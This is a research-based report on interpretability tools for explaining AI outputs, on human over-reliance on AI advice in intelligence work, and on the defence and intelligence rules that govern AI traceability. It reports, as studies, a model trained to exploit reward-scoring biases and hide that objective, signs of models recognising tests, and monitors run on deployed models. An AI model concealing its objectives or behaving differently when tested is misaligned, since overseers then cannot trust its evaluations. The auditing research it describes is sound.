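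The researchers tested for causation by editing the descriptions. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the description at the end of the first line suggested that it already planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions back into activations. They then added the difference to the model's own activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention succeeded only about half the time. In another test, they changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in descriptions of a scoring rule, and the model followed the user's instructions more often. That result is more convincing because the edit contained no word that the model could simply repeat.

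The method also helped researchers find out why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker well before any obvious clue appeared in the text. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English with their replies left untranslated. An agency could trace a fault from a description to the lineage record in the same way, but only if the record covers the supplier's fine-tuning data.

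### How far to trust a translation

The descriptions contain many invented details. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions contradicted the model's input text or had no support in it. For example, the input mentioned a singer's real name, and the description contained three different invented names.

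The descriptions were still informative. A judge model that saw only the description identified properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, 79–86% of the time, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. Descriptions can be informative and still contain unsupported claims because training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor, true or not. Some unsupported claims may also describe an inference made by the model being explained. A check against the English prompt would reject "The user is Russian", but that claim was the most useful clue in the case above.

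Lek and colleagues found that invented claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate. Lek's group proposes a different training reward that limits the increase. Anthropic's researchers trust general themes more than specific details, and trust claims more when they recur at neighbouring words. An inspector might find "the question assumes the missiles are there" at many points in the warehouse query and "a 2019 inspection by Colonel Petrov" at only one. The first claim would be worth testing with a replay, while the second would probably be an invention.

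Activation oracles answer questions about a model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a prompt with blank slots for the activations, followed by a question such as "Is the model hiding a secret word?" An inspector could ask whether the model treated two reports as coming from one informant, but the question can suggest an answer. With the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, rewording a question shifted scores by about ten percentage points.

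Oracles also give no indication of the confidence of their answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate it, using models trained to keep a word secret. The best method was to list the possible answers in advance and have the oracle score each one, which also made the oracle more accurate. For the warehouse, the list could be "one informant", "two informants" and "unknown", but this method would not help with a cause that nobody had thought of.

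The translator is a language model with its own knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses results in which explanations drew on the translator's processing instead of the inspected model's. It also argues that reading activations can outperform reading the transcript only where the activations contain something the transcript doesn't. An oracle that correctly reports "the text concerns missiles" therefore adds very little to what the transcript already shows. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, make the translation easier to check by splitting it into two steps. One model reconstructs the source text from the activations, and a separate model answers questions from that reconstruction, which the inspector can also read.

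The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that reads out the concepts present at a middle layer by applying one fixed calculation to the activations, without a second language model that could introduce false details. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards noisy data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

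### Finding a planted objective

The best way to test these tools is to have investigators use them on a model with a flaw they don't know about. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases in the software that scores models' answers, such as higher scores for recipes that include chocolate, and to conceal that it was doing so. It gave the model and some of its training data to four teams. Three found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its data, did not.

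Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with AI agents as investigators. Agents that could use the text translations sometimes found the objective without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not improve the agents' results. They had features for single habits, such as adding chocolate, but none that connected the habits to their common cause. Translations from a later layer of the model didn't show the connection either, so failing to find it may only mean that the investigator chose the wrong layer. When agents could search the early training data, which included documents describing the biases, searching worked well and the translations added nothing.

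Agencies also test models before they buy them, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, flagging a transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions suggested awareness of being tested. In ten evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, no transcript contained a written mention of being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers say the percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how strongly the model believed it was being tested.

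### Where the laboratories have put their effort

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on safety work likely to produce results within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate activations into text have worked better, and they are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its deployed models. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

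The change is happening partly because written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators also increasingly need to know what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved, for example when it attacked real computer systems.

A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress (Smith and seven colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). An agency shouldn't expect a complete explanation of "likely" from either laboratory soon, but it may get tools that point to a cause worth testing. AISI warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers understand their limits poorly.

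### What access an agency needs

Anyone who wants to read or change a model's activations needs to run it on a system that exposes them. Having the weights is the simplest way to get that access.

| What the agency has | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers only | Change the prompt or documents and compare many runs |
| The probability of each output word as well | Detect smaller effects with fewer runs |
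| Weights that it can inspect | Compute gradients, train probes, build graphs and translate or alter activations |
| Weights and training data | Also search for the source of a fault and test it by retraining |

If the agency has the weights and can replay a query exactly, it doesn't need to log activations, because the replay produces them again. That saves a lot of storage. One layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces 8,192 numbers per token, so at two bytes each, the activations for a 10,000-token prompt would take about 160 MB for that layer alone.

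Anthropic has released translators for open Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The warehouse model would probably need its own, because the contractor's fine-tuning changed the weights. That would mean training a verbaliser as large as the model, plus a reconstructor, and probably retraining both after each major update.

If a closed model is installed on the agency's servers but its weights stay encrypted inside a protected machine, the agency can send it queries but can't see the activations needed for an explanation. The agency could negotiate for the supplier to include a probe or translator in the program running on that machine, so that each answer comes with an explanation and the weights stay secret.

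The agency can compute Shapley values for the six reports even if it has only the supplier's interface. The reports form 64 combinations, so running each 100 times would take 6,400 queries. Suppose "likely" appears in 20% of runs without the two reports about missile crates, and in 70% of runs with either or both, regardless of which other reports are included. Removing just one of the two would leave the rate at 70%, so testing reports one at a time would make both look irrelevant, but each has a Shapley value of 25 percentage points. The agency can't vary standing instructions that the supplier keeps hidden, so it would miss any effect they had.

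The supplier could run its own internal tools on the logged query and send the agency the result. But the supplier would then choose the tool, the layer to examine and the findings to pass on, even though its own product may be at fault. If the supplier attributed the output to something in the prompt, the agency could check this by replaying the query.

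## What explanations do to people's decisions

An accurate explanation of a model can still lead an analyst to a worse decision. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*) to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems. Gunning's 2017 programme update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions a user might ask a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?" The developers tested whether explanations improved users' understanding, trust and task performance (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*). These need to be measured separately, because a user can trust a system more without using it any better.

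### How a decision experiment works

A full experiment compares four arrangements on questions whose answers the researchers already know:

1. A person decides alone.
2. The AI decides alone.
3. A person decides after seeing the AI's answer.
4. A person decides after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation.

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers need to compare people who see the AI's answer and explanation with people who see only the answer. Without the answer-only group, they may credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the answer. They also need to test the AI alone, or they can miss that the person is making the result worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this problem throughout earlier research. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI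 alone was right 87.0% of the time.

Overall accuracy also hides which mistakes people make. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice that deserves acceptance. In this invented example, analysts answer 100 yes-or-no questions about warehouses, and the AI's advice is right on 80 of them:

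| | AI's answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 72 | 78 |

The explanation raises analysts' accuracy from 72% to 78%, but the share of the AI's errors they catch falls from 60% to 30%. It has mainly made them more willing to agree with the AI. An analyst who accepted every answer without reading it would have been right 80% of the time.

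Whether extra agreement helps depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the explanation changes accuracy in this example by

0.15*p* − 0.30(1 − *p*)

This is negative whenever *p* is below two-thirds. A rival service that learned to fool the system could push *p* that low on the questions it cared about, and the analysts would now be worse at noticing.

### What explanations add to advice

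Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 online workers and chose questions on which the AI and the average person were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Some workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, and others answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test. After screening, each condition had about 100 people. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. When the words that had most influenced the AI were highlighted, accuracy was 88%, not significantly different. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a human expert wrote them.

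Explanations had no overall effect, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, where explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on that task were easy to see, so the workers learned to rely on it less.

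The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, who combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They put the results on a common scale, Hedges' *g*:

*g* = (average score with the AI − average score in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

with a small correction for sample size. Suppose analysts working alone score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.64, the average gain over people working alone, would raise their score to 76.4. Compared with whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, the combination had a *g* of −0.23, a loss of 2.3 points on the same scale. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

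The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered accuracy (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to overrule the AI.

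The kind of task also mattered. Combinations lost accuracy when people chose from fixed options (*g* of −0.27) and seemed to gain when people produced something open-ended, such as text (0.19, though this could be chance because only 34 results were of this kind). Drafting a paragraph about the warehouse is open-ended, while settling on "likely" is closer to choosing from fixed options. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to how any one system will perform.

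Some of this evidence is dated. Bansal and colleagues could find no software that wrote reasonable explanations for the logic questions, but current language models do this easily. Their main result may still hold, because explanations written by experts didn't help either. AI accuracy has changed more than AI explanations have. If models now outperform people at more tasks, the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found implies that a human check will lower accuracy more often than it did in 2023. An agency can test for this only on questions where it later learns whether the person or the AI was right.

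### Sources and visible reasoning

Language models usually explain their answers, and many add links to sources. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with answers from an invented model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

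| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. As in the warehouse example, the explanation raised overall accuracy, by about three percentage points, but led people to reject fewer of the wrong answers. Sources alone worked best, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones.

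However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, and people opened at least one on only 26% of the occasions when they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time and those who didn't 24.2%. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of clicking. Sources also made people more confident in their final answers when Theta was wrong. These sources were real and mostly accurate, whereas an analyst who opens a planted report will see the wrong answer confirmed.

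Contradictions in the explanation also helped people spot wrong answers. One answer put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is about half. People rejected 30.3% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues collected these answers in mid-2024. If newer models' explanations contain fewer contradictions, their remaining errors will be harder to spot.

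Readers are worst at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario, along with the model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had planted one kind of error in some of the reasoning and asked each person whether the reasoning they saw contained an error.

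| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Since 15.5% of readers reported an error where there was none, some of the 39.4% were probably guessing. Readers agreed with the verdict almost as much when a step was missing as when the reasoning was sound. Compared with a neutral tone, phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered the odds of a reader reporting an error by about 39%, but barely changed how much people said they trusted the model. An agency that surveyed its analysts about trust would therefore miss the effect.

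Analysts might do better with facts than people did with moral scenarios, which have no agreed answer and which Park and colleagues chose as a hard case. But the test was also easy in one way, because it asked people directly to look for an error and the picture contained what they needed to find it. An analyst reading the warehouse rationale would have no such help, because nothing in a passage about crates and guards would reveal that the word "still" had changed the answer.

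People have also had little practice at reading a model's reasoning. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that general users have no established way to read it, because the main commercial products often hide the text. The paper also surveyed nine experienced users, eight of whom read such reasoning sometimes or often.

### Aircraft, cadets and officials

Automation bias and algorithm aversion have both contributed to deaths in military operations. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft, killing three people. Operating practice had favoured the automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite error in 1988, when the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's combat system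 had correctly identified as civilian.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then received advice, without an explanation, from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after seeing it.

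People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched their answers after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust AI too much. The evidence is indirect, because the measure doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones.

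Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could check the answer, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the analysis included only the trials in these rounds with wrong advice, and adjusted for differences such as age and skill in the practice rounds, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

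The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as algorithm aversion. That figure is doubtful because it seems to include trials where the advice matched the person's first answer, although the paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted it. With 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be about 524 trials in total, and the paper counts 516. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would therefore count as having rejected correct advice.

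Senior officials may react to AI differently from people sorting aircraft. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) is an Alan Turing Institute study of how British decision-makers respond to "AI-enriched" intelligence, which comes wholly or partly from AI analysis. It was commissioned by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for ministers. The researchers spoke to 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to an imaginary threat to an election, using invented output from an AI classifier.

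The officials examined the AI's findings much more sceptically than they normally examine other intelligence. They were more willing to believe that AI could identify an event than that it could determine the cause. All were uncomfortable with a model they couldn't interpret and wanted other sources to corroborate its findings. Only a minority asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained it. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, which left others out of parts of it. One participant felt unable to decide because they knew so little about AI.

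Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that officials may have behaved differently because researchers were watching. The exercise also had no right answer, so it can't show whether officials were too sceptical. It took place in January 2024, and the researchers expected officials to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve applies to officials, the riskiest period could be when they know AI moderately well.

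### How far the results carry over

None of these experiments measured how many of a language model's errors working intelligence analysts caught. Cadets are the closest substitute, and Kahn and colleagues describe their cadet study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Experienced officers may behave differently from students who took part for very little course credit.

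It isn't obvious which way professionals would differ from online workers. An analyst who has followed a port for ten years might see at once that a claim about it is wrong, which an online worker could not. Professionals also know that mistakes can kill people, whereas the online workers stood to lose a few cents. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference by type of participant, although few of the studies they analysed resemble intelligence work.

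Systems in laboratory studies are wrong often enough for people to notice. Theta was wrong half the time. Bansal's review classifiers were wrong 16% of the time, and participants saw the right answer after each round. A deployed system might be wrong once in 200 answers. An analyst who used it ten times a day would meet about one error a month and might never learn of it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. The laboratory figures may therefore understate how easily analysts would miss a rare error.

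Time pressure also differs. The aircraft task is similar in speed to the work of a targeting cell, but it involves only one picture and three features. Kim's participants had no time limit, yet spent less than a minute and a half per question on average. An analyst with a week could read all six warehouse reports, but the 72 seconds available to a member of a fast targeting team would be too short. Results from a quick task with no reading are a poor guide to decisions in either setting.

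### Ways to reduce over-reliance

One remedy is to have the analyst write down a judgement before seeing the AI's output. Every participant in the aircraft experiments did this, so those experiments can't show whether it helped. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea with 199 people, comparing ordinary explanations with designs that made people decide before seeing the advice, wait for it or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people most disliked the ones that reduced it most. For the warehouse, the log could record the analyst's first judgement next to the model's output, which would also let a later inspector see whether the model had changed the analyst's mind.

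Showing people the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. Bansal's participants did well with a confidence score, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that such scores made no significant difference across the experiments they combined. Bansal and colleagues also tried an adaptive display that gave reasons for the AI's choice when the AI was confident and for both options when it wasn't. People agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their accuracy didn't improve.

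A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the AI is right, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their classifier's scores before showing them. The model's "likely" about the warehouse has not been corrected this way. Readers also have to understand the score, and Hughes and colleagues recall evidence to Britain's Covid-19 inquiry that former prime minister Boris Johnson had struggled with key terms and statistics.

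Most official proposals favour training as the remedy. In *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs*, Ellison (2026) argues that analysts need to be able to ask which questions an AI tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output represents, but don't need to know how to build one. That is sensible, but the essay doesn't test whether such training helps analysts catch more errors.

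The cadets' results are weaker evidence for training than they look. Cadets differ from the public in selection, motivation and military discipline, and they were tested three years later. The gap also remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for knowledge and experience of AI, neither of which predicted who would follow wrong advice, so familiarity with AI alone probably doesn't explain it. A short course could even backfire if it moved beginners into the overconfident part of Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

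The aircraft experiments tested something close to a provenance warning. Some participants read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training", and others that it was still in testing. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time after advice from the tested adviser and 4.6% after advice from the one still in testing. The young members of the public switched at almost the same rate under both labels, 11.7% and 11.4%. So a warning about origin can change trained people's behaviour, but it couldn't make them more accurate here because the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either label.

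These studies did not test the warnings an agency would most want, such as "an AI wrote this source" or "this informant may be deceptive". Hughes and colleagues also heard that describing a tool in detail might lead decision-makers to give it more weight and disregard other sources. They recommend keeping technical material out of the main assessment, making details available on request, and giving a short expert briefing before decisions that rest heavily on AI. They also propose that an official body accredit the systems, so that a minister does not have to judge the model personally.

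### Accuracy or reasons

If explanations seldom improve decisions, an agency might do better to spend its effort on testing. London similarly argues that evidence of reliability should count for more than an explanation. In medicine, treatments with convincing theories behind them have failed in trials. On this view, a plausible theory is weak evidence that something works, and asking for one can distract from measuring whether it works.

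The experiments support London on this point. Unlike an explanation, an error rate doesn't tempt anyone to agree with a particular wrong answer.

Apart from improving accuracy, the main argument for giving reasons is that they give a supervisor something specific to dispute. A supervisor who has to approve a single answer can't do that knowing only that the system is right 90% of the time. If the answer rests on a claim that no lorries have left since March, the supervisor can object that the cited report covers only February. British intelligence before the Iraq war is an example of what happens without such objections. Hughes and colleagues recount that Lord Butler's 2004 review found that several key judgements had not reflected the limits of the underlying evidence, and that it called for a culture that encourages challenge.

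Decision experiments also measure only the first decision, which people often make in under two minutes. An inspector has weeks, and can replay the query and read every report. An explanation that makes a hurried analyst too ready to agree could still help the inspector find the cause of a mistake. The results from online workers are therefore weak evidence of how useful explanations are in an investigation.

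London's argument also depends on a record of reliability, which the agency may lack for questions like the one about the warehouse. Even a good record can go out of date. Hughes and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of machine-learning models deteriorated over time as their input data drifted away from their training data. An adversary has a strong incentive to speed up this deterioration.

The case for giving reasons depends on the reasons being the real ones. If the rationale omits whatever drove the model, a supervisor can refute every line of it without addressing the cause of the output. But an official who must justify a decision mostly needs reasons that support the answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it, which is how Kim and colleagues define an explanation. A commander who acts on "likely" can't justify that by quoting the model's error rate, and doesn't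 need an account of its internal workings either. The justification has to come from the six reports, so somebody has to have read them.

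## What defence and intelligence rules require, and what inspections found

American law requires the intelligence agencies to have rules for auditing and documenting their AI, and their own directive requires them to track where each model came from. None of the main public texts requires a system to show why it produced a particular answer. A Pentagon principle comes closer, but it is in a policy memorandum, which officials can set aside more easily than a law.

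### The statute and Directive 505

Section 3334m of title 50, in the U.S. Code's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*, is the strongest of these texts because Congress enacted it. Most of its duties fall on the Director of National Intelligence, who has to write policies for the agencies. By 22 December 2024, the Director had to set minimum guidelines on:

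- how to audit models "as necessary", and which documents to give the auditor
- when to monitor, retrain or retire a model
- how contracts should hold suppliers to performance objectives
- what documentation suppliers must provide
- how to document synthetic or altered training data.

The Director must review these policies every year. Amendments in December 2025 extended them, as far as possible, to publicly available models hosted in classified environments. Each agency head must now evaluate how the agency's AI performs, including its transparency and accountability. The law leaves the detail to the Director, so a weak audit policy could still comply.

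The main policy is ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), known as Directive 505. Avril Haines, then the Director, signed it on 17 January 2025, about four weeks after the deadline. Most of its provisions are mandatory. Agencies must audit their AI periodically, track each model's provenance from start to finish, and enter every model in a central registry. They must give at least 30 days' notice of an expected change that could seriously harm another agency's work. Where relevant, a system's design must let analysts follow the standards for judgements and sources described earlier.

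In the warehouse case, the agency would have to register the model and tell the commander that AI had substantially influenced the assessment, unless security or operational reasons prevented it. The analyst would remain accountable for the judgement and would have to be able to reject the model's answer.

Directive 505 does not list what a log must contain or how long an agency must keep it. It requires traceability between inputs and outputs only "to the maximum extent practicable". An agency that decided it wasn't practicable to store the full text of the six reports and the random seed might comply with the directive and still be unable to replay the query.

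The agency also audits itself, as its own staff must be able to check the results but the directive doesn't require an outside auditor. An agency can waive the minimum practices for managing risk if it reports the waiver within three days. Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who put an unclassified question about the port to a free chatbot would therefore create no registry entry.

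Government lawyers wrote separate guidance for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt for many uses. That guidance, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), is mainly about protecting information on Americans. It says agencies "should explore" ways to mark such information so that they can trace it to the model and activity that produced it. They should also consider "what documentation, if any," is appropriate for prompts designed to return such information. These are suggestions, and they would help with the warehouse only if the answer contained information about an American.

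### What the 2026 memorandum changed

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which rescinded and replaced NSM-25, the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. Directive 505's clauses on impact assessments, restrictions on use and minimum practices for managing risk rely on NSM-25 and its companion framework, so they now refer to a withdrawn policy.

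The rest of the directive does not depend on NSM-25. It cites the 1947 National Security Act, the AI statute and an older executive order as its authority, so the rescission did not by itself cancel the duties on audits, provenance and registration. However, ODNI was reviewing all its directives in April 2026 and could change them. The interim guidance is in a weaker position because it also relies on a Biden executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025.

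Commentators disagree about the new memorandum. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, the privacy group EPIC objects that the memorandum has no equivalent to the old framework's prohibitions on certain uses and its minimum practices. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as a more cautious stance than the administration took in 2025.

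According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), agencies must ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that American forces depend on. The aim is to stop suppliers from interfering with military operations, but the rule could also improve the records. If an agency enforced it for every update, a supplier could no longer change the warehouse model's weights or standing instructions without the agency knowing, and each approval would leave a dated record of the change.

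The memorandum has four pillars: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring expect officials to turn these into contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). The wording of those requirements will largely determine what suppliers have to document.

### The Pentagon's "traceable" principle

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "traceable" principle is that relevant staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed, and that the methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. This principle comes closer to calling for explanations than anything in Directive 505, but it concerns the system as a whole, so staff could understand how the warehouse model works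 in general without knowing why it answered "likely".

A May 2021 memorandum added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, which the Department of Defense calls Responsible AI. They cover governance, users' trust, the life cycle of AI products, requirements, the wider research and industrial base, and the workforce. The department's 2022 implementation plan assigns each of its 64 lines of effort to a particular office. Under the governance tenet, the plan aims for continuous oversight of how the department uses AI.

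Alissa Czyz directed a review of this work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. She says in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo, not a "department instruction". The Pentagon has indicated that its staff should implement the tenets, but these don't have the force of a rule.

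The January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, changed the emphasis. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that the strategy calls for an "AI first" force and sets new timelines for development. The strategy also redefines part of Responsible AI as using models free from supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This change concerns who controls a model and does not make its outputs easier to trace.

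The strategy also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes as central to the effort. The board meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery. It could therefore waive a documentation rule that rests only on the 2020 principles, but not section 3334m.

| Text | What it asks for | How binding it is | Position in late 2026 |
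|---|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3334m | Policies on audits, monitoring and suppliers' documents | Law, mainly binding the Director to write policies | In force, with the December 2025 amendments |
| Directive 505 | Periodic audits, provenance tracking, a model registry, notice to readers | Mandatory for intelligence agencies, with exemptions | Independent of NSM-25 except for its risk rules |
| Interim guidance on foundation models | Ways to trace information on Americans to a model | Mostly suggestions on traceability | Uncertain, because two policies behind it are gone |
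| "Traceable" principle and the six tenets | Understanding, auditable methods, documentation, monitoring | Policy memoranda | Still used by GAO as a yardstick, but open to waiver |
| January 2026 strategy | Faster adoption, measured by effect on the mission | Order from the Secretary | In force |

### Britain, NATO and the European Union

The first part of the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, Joint Service Publication 936, is mandatory for ministry staff. The directive puts into practice five principles from 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires the people concerned to appropriately understand both a system and its outputs, and designers must build in ways for them to do so. This goes further than the American principle because it covers outputs, although "appropriately" leaves a good deal to the project team's judgement. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a progress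 report from its senior officers for responsible AI, describes an advisory panel that includes academics, companies and civil society.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy lists "explainability and traceability" as one of six principles. Members agreed that AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with checks by NATO or national authorities. The commitment is political, so an inspector couldn't enforce it against a member whose system kept no logs.

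The EU's AI Act is more specific about logging. A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot dangerous situations and monitor how it operates. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, the log must include:

- the start and end of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input that produced a match
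- the people who verified the result.

Apart from the start and end times, that is similar to what the inspector needs for the warehouse. But the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the warehouse model. The exclusion depends on the use, not the type of organisation. If a supplier sold the same image classifier to an army and a police force, the Act could cover the police version but not the army's.

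### How defence AI is tested

The developer normally tests the system first, measuring its errors on labelled data kept out of training. Government testers then check whether the system meets its written requirements. After that, a separate test organisation within the army, navy or air force gives the system to ordinary users under realistic conditions. For the largest weapons programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the test plans and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that office's staff cut by about half.

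AI software doesn't always follow this route. A unit may subscribe to it as a service, and the supplier may update it every few weeks. The legal requirement for realistic testing before full production was written with major weapons programmes in mind. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) describes an Army programme, Project Linchpin, which has a contract for test and evaluation services, so another company may do some of the testing.

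Officials at all five agencies that GAO examined had trouble deciding how to test AI before and after buying it. Staff at NIST, the standards body, told GAO that no well-defined tests work for every AI system. Government-wide purchasing guidance recommends testing with data that the supplier can't access and that resemble the data the system will handle in use. The guidance doesn't cover national security systems, but the precaution makes just as much sense for them, because a supplier that has seen the test data can train its model to do well on them.

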